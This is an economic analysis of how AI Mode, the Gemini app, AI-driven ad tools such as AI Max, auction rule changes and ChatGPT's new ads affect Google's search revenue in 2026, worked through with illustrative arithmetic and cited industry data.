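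As the last column shows, the effect on revenue depends on which searches AI Mode replaces. If the replaced searches earned *v* units each, an AI Mode query changes revenue by *r − dv*. With *r* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.4, Google breaks even when *v* is 0.75. AI Mode would not reduce revenue if it mainly replaced searches for explanations, which rarely carry ads. If shoppers moved to it first and the replaced searches earned 1.5 units each, Google would lose 0.3 units per AI Mode query.

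Google has not published *r*, *d*, or the value of the replaced searches, so the figures above only illustrate the arithmetic.

Selling ads in AI Mode in more countries could turn a loss into a gain without changing how AI Mode works. Suppose that half of AI Mode use, weighted by the value of ordinary searches in each country, is in the United States, roughly the country's share of Alphabet's revenue. If an AI Mode query earns 0.6 there and nothing elsewhere, the worldwide average is 0.3. With *d* at 0.4, Google gains 0.2 on each American query and loses 0.4 on each foreign one, an average loss of 0.1. If foreign queries also earned 0.6, Google would gain an average of 0.2 per query.

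This may describe much of the third quarter, because Google sold no AI Mode ads outside the United States until the quarter ended. The first ten countries will close only part of the gap because they exclude many of the richest advertising markets.

### What Schindler's statements imply

If most AI Mode queries are incremental, as Schindler claimed, and each of the others replaces one ordinary search, then *d* is below 0.5. He also said that AI Mode had slowed revenue growth. If he meant that search revenue would have been higher without it, then *r* must be smaller than *dv*. An AI Mode query must then earn less than half as much as a replaced search, or less than 2 cents if a replaced search earns 4 cents.

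This inference depends on reading both statements strictly. Schindler may only have meant that revenue grew more slowly than queries, which could be true even if AI Mode were adding revenue. The newest AI Mode queries may also be replacing more valuable searches than earlier ones did, and an average over all AI Mode queries would then obscure a recent loss.

Whether a query is "incremental" also depends on how Google counts. A shopper who once made one search worth 4 cents may now ask AI Mode four questions. Google could call three of them incremental, since only one replaced a search. If the whole conversation earns 3 cents, Google earns a cent less from this shopper even though 75% of the queries were incremental. In the formula, *d* is 0.25 and *r* is about 0.19, because the 3 cents are spread over four queries. Google could therefore earn less from every conversation about a purchase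 than from the search it replaced, even if most queries are incremental.

AI Mode accounted for only 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data, which is still too small a share to change total revenue much. With *d* at 0.4, Google's search revenue would be about 0.7% lower than without AI Mode if *r* were 0.3, and about 0.7% higher if *r* were 0.5. In a quarter with $63 billion of search revenue, that is a loss or gain of around $450 million. If AI Mode's share rose to 30%, the same values of *d* and *r* would give a loss or gain of almost 4%.

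Google can influence *d* by making AI Mode easier or harder to reach. Links from AI Overviews into AI Mode, for instance, draw in people who began with an ordinary search. In September 2025, a Google employee wrote that AI Mode would become the default way to search, then said two days later that he had not meant it was replacing the main product. After Google's share price fell in October 2026, one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Chrome's search bar. Rijo notes that nobody confirmed the report and that the user still had the button in other sessions. Google was also expanding ads in AI Mode that week, so there is little reason to think it was pulling back from the product.

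Keeping shoppers on the ordinary search page would protect revenue for a while, but it could send them to ChatGPT. If a shopper would otherwise have left for a rival, whatever AI Mode earns from them is a gain for Google.

### The Gemini app

People can also use the Gemini app instead of Google Search, and the app earns money differently. It now has more than a billion monthly users. That number grew by 54% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but by only about 5% in the final three months of that period. In its documents for the quarter, Alphabet doesn't mention ads in the app or give figures for the app's revenue, paying subscribers or daily use.

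A question that moves from Search to an app without ads has an *r* of zero, so Google loses the whole value of the search unless a subscription makes up for it. Google has been giving people more reasons to subscribe. From October 9, 2026, it limited free accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models they could previously choose, Rijo reported. Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model that Google released four days later, is available to consumers only on the two more expensive plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra. Those subscribers can also use it in AI Mode, so some of what they pay supports Search, although none of it appears in search revenue.

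Alphabet reports subscription revenue together with app store fees and sales of devices such as Pixel phones. These brought in about $14.3 billion in the third quarter, the remainder of Google's $96.3 billion in services revenue after subtracting ads on Search, YouTube and other companies' sites. Gemini subscriptions are probably only a small part of that, because the total also includes YouTube's paid services, which have more than 150 million subscribers, counting free trials.

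In a hypothetical case where 3% of a billion Gemini app users paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $7.2 billion a year, or $7.20 per user. An ordinary search earns about 4 cents, so that equals the revenue from 180 searches a year, or about three and a half a week. Google would earn more overall if the average user gave up fewer searches than that for the app. Many regular chatbot users may have given up more. The households that Padilla and colleagues followed made about seven fewer searches a week after they started using a chatbot.

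That comparison overstates the lost search revenue, because most searches carry no ads. If people mainly ask the Gemini app for explanations and help with writing, the searches they give up may be worth far less than 4 cents each. The comparison also overstates the new subscription revenue. Some subscribers already paid Google for extra storage, which the AI plans include, so only part of their fee is new revenue.

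Some of the Gemini app's users would otherwise have chosen a rival. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish the size of its panel or its margins of error. The shares also don't show whether people switched, since Gemini's could have risen because new people started using AI assistants. Still, if even a modest part of the increase came from prompts that would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT, the Gemini app has kept some users within reach of Google's products without drawing them away from Search.

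Google could place ads in the Gemini app later, using formats it has tested in AI Mode. Any ad revenue would come from queries that now earn nothing, but ads could also drive users to rivals or make paid plans more attractive.

### The cost of an answer

An AI answer also costs more to produce than an ordinary results page, because a large model generates the text word by word. In February 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with an AI model probably cost about ten times as much as an ordinary search.

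On the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai reported that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025. Google reported further reductions for AI Mode in 2026. It publishes only percentages, so outsiders can't tell how many cents an answer costs.

If an AI answer cost 1 cent before the 78% cut, it would cost 0.22 cents after it. An AI Mode query with *r* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.4 adds 0.1 units of revenue, or 0.4 cents if an ordinary search earns 4 cents. Google would have lost 0.6 cents on each such query before the cut and would make about 0.18 cents after it. With *r* at 0.3 and the same *d*, however, each query reduces revenue by 0.4 cents, so Google would be worse off even if computing were free.

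If AI Mode handled 6.8% of 5 trillion searches a year, its 340 billion answers would cost about $750 million at 0.22 cents each. That is about 0.3% of Google's annual search revenue of around $250 billion, though the real cost could be several times higher or lower.

Google's total cost can rise even as the cost per answer falls. AI Mode queries more than doubled every quarter in the product's first year, so they grew more than sixteenfold. Even if each answer had become 78% cheaper over that year, the total cost would have grown to about three and a half times its starting level. Google may also spend part of the savings on better answers, by having the model reason for longer or run more searches, which takes more computing power per question.

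### Mobile search and YouTube Shorts

Pichai told investors that Google was handling AI in Search as it had the move to mobile phones more than a decade earlier, by building the best experience for users before making money from it. The comparison is appealing because investors also worried about mobile search. Phones had small screens, and people were less willing to buy things on them, so advertisers paid less per click.

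Google's annual reports from that time show a different pattern from the one in 2026:

| | Paid clicks | Cost per click | Revenue from Google's own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | +34% | −12% | +19% |
| 2013 | +25% | −8% | +20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% |

The figures are not fully comparable, because the click and price figures for 2012 and 2013 include ads on partner sites, and the 2026 revenue figure includes ads on Gmail, Maps and Play. Phones were also only one reason the price of a click fell, along with exchange rates and growth in countries with cheaper ads. But the difference between the two periods is large. During the shift to mobile, Google got many more clicks at lower prices, and revenue from its own sites kept growing by about 20% a year. In the third quarter of 2026, growth in clicks slowed while prices rose.

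Google could solve the mobile problem by helping advertisers sell more to people on phones, and in 2013 it combined phone and desktop ads in the same campaigns. Phones also still showed a list of links, with ads that looked much like those on a computer. AI Mode's problem seems to be that too few queries lead to an ad click. Higher bids make each click worth more to Google, but they add little revenue from queries that have no ad or that the AI has already answered. The comparison is imperfect because AI Mode was still a small part of Search in 2026, and other things may have slowed the growth in clicks.

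YouTube Shorts, a feed of short vertical videos, is a closer match because it competed with a product Google already owned. In April 2022, Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's chief financial officer, said Shorts was slightly slowing YouTube's revenue growth as it took up more of people's viewing time. YouTube's ad revenue later fell for three quarters in a row, by about 2%, 8% and 3% from a year earlier, although advertisers were also cutting back elsewhere.

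Shorts caught up in a little over three years. In the United States, its earnings relative to ordinary YouTube videos more than doubled in the year to early 2024. AdExchanger reported that viewing was still growing quickly later that year, when people watched more than 70 billion Shorts a day. By July 2025, an hour of Shorts earned as much in the United States as an hour of ordinary video, and in October Alphabet said Shorts earned more. YouTube's ad revenue grew from $29.2 billion in 2022 to $36.1 billion in 2024.

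Shorts shows that Google can close a large gap between an old product and a new one that replaces it. If AI Mode took as long after Schindler's statement as Shorts took after Porat's, it would catch up with ordinary search in early 2030. The gap was easier to close for Shorts, though. Google can put an ad between any two videos, whatever they are about, and the viewer has to watch it or swipe past it. An ad in AI Mode has to fit the question, and advertisers have no reason to bid on most questions. Google also compares Shorts with other videos by the hour, while queries in AI Mode can increase without any increase in shopping, so AI Mode could earn as much per purchase as ordinary search and still earn less per query.

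At least part of the gap looks temporary. During the third quarter, Google had no ads in AI Mode outside the United States and none on follow-up questions anywhere, so it earned nothing on many queries that advertisers would have paid for. The part more likely to last comes from shoppers who click on one ad where they used to click on three. That part will shrink only if advertisers pay more for the remaining click.

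American data would separate these better than worldwide figures, because Google has sold AI Mode ads in the United States the longest and introduced ads on follow-up questions there first. But Alphabet does not report AI Mode revenue by country. Its fourth-quarter results will include about two months of the new ads, but only as part of total Search revenue, which the Christmas season also affects.

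## How Google gets more clicks and higher prices from advertisers

Google's search revenue can grow faster than people's interest in buying things. Even if the number of people shopping for car insurance stays the same, Google can earn more by showing insurers' ads on searches that used to have no ads, or by charging more for each click. It has done both since 2025, which helped to offset any revenue it lost to AI Mode and rival chatbots. Advertisers pay for this growth, so it can last only while the extra clicks bring them enough sales.

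### Ads on searches that no keyword covered

In a traditional search campaign, an insurer chooses its keywords, writes its ads and picks the page each ad leads to. With an "exact match" keyword, the ad appears only on searches with the same meaning. "Phrase match" and "broad match" allow looser variations.

AI Max, which Google launched in May 2025, is a setting within such a campaign. Smarter Ecommerce's *The Ultimate Guide to AI Max for Google Search* (2026) lists its three parts. Search term matching lets Google show the ad on other queries that seem relevant based on the advertiser's keywords, ads and web pages. Text customization lets Google rewrite the ad, and final URL expansion lets it choose which page of the advertiser's site to open. An insurer that bids only on "car insurance quote" could now reach a parent who asks whether to add a newly qualified driver to the family policy,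 with a headline about young drivers and a link to the page for adding one.

With Performance Max, advertisers hand more of the work to Google. They supply a budget, a goal and material for the ads. According to *AI in Ads Optimization*, a guide from the software vendor CommerceV3, Google then chooses the bids, the final ad and where to show it, including on Search, YouTube, Gmail and Discover. Ginny Marvin, Google's ads liaison, told Smarter Ecommerce that AI Max uses the same technology as the search part of Performance Max.

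These campaigns usually rely on automated bidding, in which the advertiser sets a target and Google sets the bid in each auction. The target can be an average cost per conversion, where a conversion is an action the advertiser values, such as a purchase or a request for a quote. It can also be a return on ad spend (ROAS), which is sales divided by advertising cost, so $400 of sales from $100 of ads is a ROAS of 400%. Google doesn't guarantee that the advertiser will hit either target. On Search, the insurer still pays the auction price for every click, even if no visitor buys a policy.

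Schindler said in October 2025 that AI Max had opened up billions of queries in a quarter, but that is a small share of Google's searches. Google handles about 1.25 trillion searches a quarter, so five billion would be 0.4% of them. If each earned 21 cents, the rough average for a search with ads, they would bring in about $1 billion, a little under 2% of quarterly search revenue. They probably earn less, because advertisers had not thought them worth targeting.

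Some of these queries may also have carried ads already. In Alphabet's transcript, Schindler described them as queries that advertisers "weren't reaching before". That could include a search where three rival insurers were already bidding. AI Max would then add a fourth bidder and perhaps raise the price, but it would not raise the share of queries that are monetised. By July 2026, according to PPC Land, he was making the stronger claim that the searches "weren't really monetizable before".

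### Google's figures and outside tests

Half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max by July 2026. Google says that advertisers who use AI Max or Performance Max get an average of 15% more conversions, or conversion value, on Search at a similar return on ad spend. PPC Land's *Google's AI Max for Search campaigns deliver meh results, industry tests reveal* reports that Google claimed 14% when it launched AI Max, and 27% for campaigns that relied mainly on exact and phrase keywords. Digiday's *'CPC pain is real'*, published in spring 2026, cites a Google figure of only 7%. In *How brands use AI Max Search campaigns*, a marketing article on Think with Google, the software company ClickUp reports 20% more incremental conversions at a 22% lower cost each.

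The early outside tests looked much worse. PPC Land's *Independent tests show AI Max underperforms traditional match types* reports a Smarter Ecommerce analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns, published in November 2025. Return on ad spend was about 35% lower for AI Max traffic than for other traffic in the same campaigns. In a four-month test described in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads AI Max Underperforming Other Match Types* (2025), the advertising specialist Xavier Mantica paid more per conversion for AI Max than for phrase match ($43.97) or exact match ($52.69).

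Andy Goodwin of the agency Brainlabs argues in Search Engine Land's *What 23 tests reveal about Google AI Max performance* that comparisons of this kind can be unfair to AI Max. An advertiser's keywords already cover the most promising searches, so any additional customers will probably cost more than the existing ones. He says advertisers should ask whether total sales rise at an extra cost they can accept.

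Search Engine Journal's *What SMEC's Data Reveals About AI Max Performance* gives figures closer to what Goodwin wants. In Smarter Ecommerce's data, the median increase in conversion value was 13%, near Google's claim, but the median cost per conversion rose 16%.

A large loss can be hard to see from those two numbers. Suppose the insurer pays $6.25 a click and one click in 40 produces a customer, so 100 customers cost it $25,000, or $250 each. AI Max then brings 13 more customers while the average cost rises by 16% to $290. The bill grows to $32,770, so the 13 extra customers cost almost $600 each. The insurer makes only $400 on a customer before advertising, so it loses almost $200 on each extra one, while Google's revenue from the insurer rises by 31%.

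This example is harsher than the typical case. The two medians may not describe the same campaign, and the median ROAS in the study hardly changed. The average is also a poor guide to any one advertiser's results, because ROAS ranged from 42% above its earlier level to 35% below it, and only 22% of campaigns ended up close to their original targets.

Brainlabs ran 23 tests at 16 advertisers and found that queries new to a campaign added 7% to its conversion value. But only 46% of those queries were new to the advertiser's account as a whole. The advertiser's other campaigns had already reached the rest, so the real gain was about 3%.

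These results may differ from Google's averages partly because of which advertisers took part. Smarter Ecommerce found that AI Max was most popular with retailers that already used broad match heavily, and Google warns such retailers to expect smaller gains. About half of the AI Max users in Smarter Ecommerce's sample also ran both Performance Max and Dynamic Search Ads, an older tool that matches ads to searches without keywords. Advertisers that start with a short list of exact keywords have more to gain.

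All of the testers have something to sell. Brainlabs manages advertising for clients. Smarter Ecommerce handles more than €500 million of ad spending for over 350 retailers, according to its podcast, *Growing Ecommerce*. It benefits when retailers feel they need help with Google's automation. But it is also a Google partner, and its finding on sales volume supports Google's.

### How auction rules change the price

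The earlier auction example with two insurers shows how much Google's rules affect the price of a click. Both insurers bid $10, and their quality scores are 8 and 5. An ad needs a rank of at least 40 to appear above the results. For every 100 searches, the first ad gets five clicks and the second gets two.

| Change to the auction | First insurer pays per click | Second insurer pays per click | Google earns per 100 searches | Average cost per click |
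|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.25 | $8.00 | $47.25 | $6.75 |
| Minimum rank rises to 45 | $6.25 | $9.00 | $49.25 | $7.04 |
| Second insurer's quality score rises to 6 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $50.83 | $7.26 |
| Minimum rank rises to 60 | $7.50 | No ad | $37.50 | $7.50 |

The minimum rank works as a reserve price, the lowest price at which a seller will sell. Raising it slightly increases revenue, but raising it a lot excludes the second insurer, and Google loses more from that than it gains from the first insurer. Cost per click is highest in the row where Google earns least, so a rising average cost per click does not always mean rising revenue.

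Quality rules can raise prices even if nobody changes a bid. In the third row, the second insurer's quality score rises, so the first has to pay more to stay ahead. The score may rise because the second insurer's ad has improved or because Google has changed how it calculates the score.

AI-written ads may be raising many advertisers' quality scores. At Brainlabs's clients, the average Quality Score, a rating out of ten that Google shows advertisers, rose from 6.8 to 7.3 after they turned on text customization. An advertiser whose score rose this much could keep its ad position for about 7% less per click if its rivals' scores stayed the same, but it would have to pay the same as before if their scores rose equally.

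### What the court found about ad prices

On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. The Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of courtroom slides, quotes his finding that Google charged "supracompetitive prices" for text ads, meaning higher than competition would have allowed. He also found that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level". If advertisers had had good alternatives, enough would have left to make such increases unprofitable.

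One of Google's methods was "squashing", which narrows the gaps between ads' quality scores and so has much the same effect as that shown in the third row of the table. Google argued that this helped smaller advertisers. The Current, a news site owned by Google's ad-technology competitor The Trade Desk, reports that Mehta rejected the argument because most ad revenue came from the same placements before and after squashing. If squashing rarely changed which ads won, it must mainly have changed what the winners paid.

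Mehta also found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations in auction prices. Google understood that some of its pricing decisions might not help advertisers, or might even leave them worse off.

The evidence came from a trial in 2023, so the judgment doesn't show how much of the price increase since 2025 comes from market power. Market power lets Google keep more of the value of a click, but advertisers can still profit when prices are above the competitive level. The insurer that makes $400 on each customer would still profit at $8 a click, or $320 per customer.

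The court said text ads had also become a worse product, because advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching. AI Max gives Google even more discretion over matching, but advertisers can turn it off. Media buyers told Digiday that AI Max was more transparent than Performance Max was at first. The court's later remedies ruling also requires Google to disclose changes to its ad auctions, as PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports.

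### The bidding change of August 2026

On August 17, 2026, Google changed how it bids for campaigns that run out of budget. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign that has a target of $10 per conversion, such as a sale, but has been paying only $5. Because the budget was too small to buy every suitable click, Google's system had been bidding lower and choosing the auctions most likely to produce cheap conversions. After the change, it bids closer to the $10 target unless the advertiser lowers that target. At $10 per conversion, a $1,000 budget would buy about 100 conversions instead of 200.

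Google earns $1,000 from this campaign either way. It earns more if the advertiser increases its budget to recover the lost sales, or if the higher bids make other advertisers pay more.

Google says that campaigns were never meant to beat their targets, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns*. It argues that advertisers can now raise their budgets without an unexpected change in cost per conversion. It also gave them six weeks to use a tool that would reset the target to $5. But the change doesn't help campaigns that pay more than their targets. *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Marvin confirmed a campaign paying $125 against a $100 target would see no improvement.

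The effect appeared within three weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*, describes Smarter Ecommerce data in which the median budget-limited campaign went from beating its target for return on ad spend (ROAS) by about 20% to roughly matching it. For a retailer with a 400% target, £100 of ads would have brought in about £480 of sales before and £400 after. At one British homeware retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week.

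Amsive's *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026) uses data from dozens of the agency's clients to compare the first week after the change with the average of the three weeks before it. The average price of a search click rose by 4% and the share of clicks that led to a conversion fell by 15%, so each conversion cost 21% more. In healthcare, clicks became about 10% cheaper, but the cost per conversion rose by 29% because a much smaller share of them led to a conversion. The increase in insurance was smaller, at about 5%.

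The data cover only one week in late August, and Amsive doesn't attribute the whole difference to Google's change. Other advertisers were adjusting their targets at the same time. Some campaigns that weren't limited by budget also got worse results, although Google hadn't meant the change to affect them.

The change may have affected Alphabet's third-quarter results, since it applied for about half the quarter. Amsive's budget-limited campaigns got fewer clicks at a higher cost per click, as happens when prices rise and budgets are fixed. The same pattern across all advertisers would slow growth in paid clicks and speed up growth in cost per click, and Alphabet reported both. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. It would also leave revenue about the same, so it can't by itself explain why revenue growth slowed.

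### Better clicks, scarcer clicks or market power

A click can become more expensive because it is more likely to lead to a sale, because more advertisers are competing for it, or because Google has used its control of the auction to charge more. Suppose the insurer's price rises by 20%, from $6.25 to $7.50:

| Reason for the increase | Clicks needed per customer | Cost per customer | What else should change |
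|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 40 | $250 | |
| Better clicks | 33 | $250 | A larger share of clicks leads to sales |
| Scarcer clicks | 40 | $300 | More bidders, or fewer ad clicks for sale |
| Market power | 40 | $300 | Prices rise after a rule change, with the same bidders and clicks |

Conversion data can show whether clicks cost more because they are better, since the cost per customer then stays the same. The data can't show whether scarcity or market power raised the price, because the insurer pays $300 per customer in both cases. Distinguishing those two causes requires a record of who bid in each auction, what they bid and which rules applied, and only Google has all of it.

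In Digiday's interviews, the agency Mediaplus said its clients' click prices had risen 10% to 15% in a year. Lauren Beerling of Collective Measures, another agency, said prices had typically risen about 10% for clients facing more competition, and as much as 25% for some. Alphabet has reported smaller increases since 2025, of roughly 3% to 7%. Its figures are worldwide averages, while agencies may be more likely to mention clients with a problem.

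Competition among advertisers probably explains part of the increase in the price of a click. Adthena, which sells software for monitoring search ads, estimated that the number of advertisers in search auctions had risen by 35% in a year. AI tools make it easier for small firms to write ads, and AI Max enters existing advertisers into more auctions. Some firms are also buying ads to replace visitors they used to get from Google's unpaid links. AI Overviews can therefore raise Google's revenue by pushing up the price of a click, even if people click on no more ads.

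There is less evidence that clicks have improved. Google said in July 2026 that its Gemini models had made it 20% better at showing highly relevant Shopping ads, but it didn't say whether shoppers bought more. Amsive's clients got worse clicks at slightly higher prices, at least in that first week. The higher cost per conversion in the AI Max tests is also evidence against a general improvement, although an advertiser that expands into less promising searches will get worse clicks on average even if its original clicks are as good as ever.

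### Clicks the advertiser would have received anyway

An ad can look profitable while bringing in few extra customers. Suppose a shoe retailer pays $1 a click for ads on searches for its own name. A thousand clicks lead to 100 sales of $80 each, a return on ad spend (ROAS) of 800%. But if 900 of the people who clicked would otherwise have used the retailer's free listing just below, the ad added only about ten sales, and the retailer spent $1,000 to gain about $800 in sales.

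Automated campaigns can make this harder to notice because they report an average. If the retailer's campaign spends another $1,000 on other searches and sells nothing, its overall ROAS is still 400%, which may be the target. The agency Advance Metrics advises against using AI Max for campaigns that cover only a firm's own name, because people who search for that name are already looking for the firm. But a retailer may hesitate to stop bidding on its name if a rival's ad could then appear above its free listing.

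Smarter Ecommerce noticed that purchases credited to AI Max tended to be smaller, which is another possible sign of the problem. The firm's *Google AI Max is A TRAP* asks how many of these purchases were new sales and how many the retailer would have made anyway.

The most reliable way to test whether ads increase sales is to stop them in some randomly chosen regions and compare total sales there with sales elsewhere. *Make AI Max work for your business* (Ervin, 2026) describes one of Google's easier experiments, available from September 2026, which compares different budgets and return targets across several campaigns. This can show an advertiser whether a bigger budget pays off, but if it counts only sales that follow an ad click, the results will still include sales to customers who would have bought anyway.

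Google earns revenue from unnecessary clicks until advertisers discover them and stop paying for them. Better measurement could therefore reduce search revenue even if people search the same way.

### How much room is left

Showing ads on searches that previously had none gives Google a one-off gain in revenue. If AI Max raised the share of searches with ads from 20% to 22% over two years, and the added searches each earned half as much as the existing ones, search revenue would rise by 5% in total, or about 2.5% a year. In the third year, Google would keep the added revenue but get no further growth from this source.

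AI Max probably still had a lot of room to grow in late 2025, when it accounted for 0.57% of ad spending in the retail accounts that Smarter Ecommerce studied. Google planned to move Dynamic Search Ads campaigns to AI Max automatically from September 2026. That will increase the number of advertisers using AI Max more than it increases revenue, because those campaigns were already reaching searches without relying on keywords.

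AI Mode gives Google a new supply of queries on which it has not yet sold ads. Until September 2026, advertisers could appear there only by using AI Max, Performance Max or broad match with automated bidding, which gave them a reason to adopt these tools. Rijo (2026) reports in *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test* that Google then began a limited test that also allows exact and phrase match keywords when the user's intention is explicit. As long as people keep asking Google new kinds of questions, it will have more queries to sell ads on, although many may be worth little.

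Advertisers' profit margins limit how far Google can raise prices, and its bidding system normally doesn't have data on those margins. Smarter Ecommerce points out that a $100 product with a 10% margin looks the same to Google as one with a 50% margin. At a return on ad spend of 400%, $100 of advertising brings in $400 of sales. The seller with the 50% margin makes $200 before paying for the ads and $100 after, while the seller with the 10% margin makes $40 and ends up losing $60. As prices rise, low-margin sellers have to drop out first, which leaves fewer bidders to push prices up.

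Advertisers with healthy margins can absorb rising ad costs for years. If Google's revenue from insurers grew by 12% a year while the number of customers they gained from its ads grew by 5%, their advertising cost per customer would rise by almost 7% a year. An insurer that now pays $250 for a customer worth $400 would have no profit left on new customers after about seven years. It would probably start looking for cheaper customers elsewhere well before then. Amsive, which also sells advertising on other channels, already tells clients that paying Google more and more can't be the long-term answer.

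## Competition for advertisers and for default placement

ChatGPT carried no ads until 2026, so advertisers could not use it to reach shoppers who asked it questions instead of searching Google. This limited how much revenue Google lost. If one in ten commercial searches moves to a chatbot without ads and advertisers keep their search budgets fixed, Google has 10% fewer clicks to sell, but advertisers bid up the price of each by about 11% and revenue stays the same. If advertisers can buy ads in the chatbot and move a tenth of their budgets there, Google's revenue falls by 10%. Real budgets are not fixed, since advertisers cut their spending when clicks cost more than they are worth, but Google still loses more revenue from the same missing searches once a rival can sell ads beside them.

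### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing ads in early February 2026 with brands such as Target and Williams-Sonoma, according to Digiday's *Marketers join OpenAI's ad pilot, nudged by FOMO*. In March, EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads will soon reach more users* reported that OpenAI would extend them to all American users of the free version and of Go, a cheap subscription. People on the more expensive Plus, Pro and Business plans don't see ads, and neither do users OpenAI believes are under 18. This means advertisers can't reach ChatGPT's highest-paying customers, who are probably among the most attractive to sell to.

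OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a format much like a search ad, with a headline, a short description and an image, placed below the answer. Instead of buying keywords, advertisers supply "context hints" about the conversations in which their product might be relevant, and OpenAI's system matches ads to conversations. As at Google, an auction weights each bid by the ad's relevance, and the price depends on the runner-up.

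PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search* reports Similarweb data from June 2026 in which the leading advertisers' ads typically appeared late in a conversation, between the 14th and 22nd turn. Similarweb also found that 46% of users who started a session with no commercial purpose showed signs of wanting to buy something before it ended. Some of these ads therefore reach people who would never have typed a commercial query into Google, so advertisers need not take the money for them out of search budgets. But a shopper may already have chosen a product by the 15th turn, and most people end their conversations before then.

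OpenAI has made ChatGPT ads much cheaper and easier to buy. At launch it asked for a minimum commitment of $250,000, but Digiday reported that ChatGPT showed too few ads for anyone to spend that much. Within about ten weeks, the minimum had fallen to $50,000 and the price per thousand views had dropped from $60 to around $25, according to Stacked Marketer's *You can now run performance-based ads on ChatGPT* (2026). In May, OpenAI opened a self-service tool and let advertisers pay by the click, with a suggested starting bid of $3 to $5, according to its announcement, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported further price cuts.

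People click on few ChatGPT ads. *ChatGPT Ads ROI* (2026), by the advertising vendor Thrad, gives a click-through rate of 0.91% during the pilot, against a benchmark of 6.4% for Google Search. At that rate, a thousand views produce about nine clicks, so an advertiser who pays $25 for those views pays about $2.75 per click. Rates differ by country, according to Similarweb panel data reported in Southern's *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.* (2026).

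### What advertisers get for their money

The best evidence on sales comes from researchers at business schools in Frankfurt and Vienna. They studied nearly 10 billion visits to 1,898 online shops between June 2025 and August 2026. Von Hoffman (2026), in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's*, reports the main results:

| | Ads in ChatGPT | Ads on Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
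| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |

Among the ChatGPT advertisers whose prices the researchers knew, the largest paid $1.72 a click. At that price, a shop gets about 52 cents of sales for each dollar of advertising. The researchers calculated that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to match the return from Google, which implies that a dollar spent on Google brought in about $3.40 of sales. A retailer that compares these returns has no reason to move money out of search. OpenAI could close the gap by cutting its price to 26 cents a click, but it would then earn 85% less from the same clicks.

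Of the 102 ChatGPT advertisers in the data, 82% recorded no purchases from their ads, but many of them may have bought too few clicks to expect a sale. If 0.37% of visits lead to a purchase, a shop that buys 100 clicks has about a 70% chance of selling nothing. The comparison also covers only online shops. A software company seeking trial sign-ups may do better, and ChatGPT's users ask many questions about software.

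OpenAI's own examples are more favourable. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) cites a retailer that earned three dollars in sales for each dollar it spent on ads. *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*, an OpenAI case study of a software firm, reports a return of about two to one. OpenAI chose these customers because their campaigns went well, yet even the retailer's return was slightly below the average for Google ads in the academic study.

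Some advertisers don't trust OpenAI's click counts. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) quotes marketers whose counts from OpenAI didn't match those from Google Analytics, a tool for measuring website visits. OpenAI says its automated ad reviewers can show up as paid visits in such tools, though it doesn't charge for them. That could explain extra visits in Google Analytics, but it doesn't explain a campaign in the article that had paid clicks and no recorded visits.

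Shoppers who follow an unpaid recommendation from ChatGPT are far more likely to buy than those who click one of its ads. Before ChatGPT introduced ads, 2.21% of visits from its recommendations led to a purchase, six times the rate later seen for its ads and almost twice the rate for Google's ads. ChatGPT's answer has presumably already persuaded these shoppers, while an ad below the answer has to compete with whatever the answer recommends. Visits from unpaid recommendations have also become more valuable over time. In roughly their first year, they earned shops less per visit than any traditional channel except paid social media, according to *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*.

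ChatGPT could hurt Google more through unpaid recommendations than through ads, because a shop pays nobody for a customer it gets from a recommendation. So far, ChatGPT sends shops few visitors. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT, LLM referrals convert worse than Google Search* reports that about 0.2% of visits to 973 online shops came from ChatGPT in the year to July 2025.

### The size of the business

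OpenAI gives its advertising revenue as an annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The latest figure from its chief financial officer is $3 billion (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). That is equivalent to $750 million a quarter, compared with the $63.35 billion that Google's "Search and other" line earned in the third quarter of 2026.

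| | Annual pace | Per quarter | Share of Google's quarterly search revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | $1bn | $0.25bn | 0.4% |
| Before the holiday season | $2bn | $0.50bn | 0.8% |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3bn | $0.75bn | 1.2% |

The last row probably overstates the size of the business, because retailers advertise heavily around Cyber Monday. All three figures come from OpenAI, a private company that doesn't publish audited accounts.

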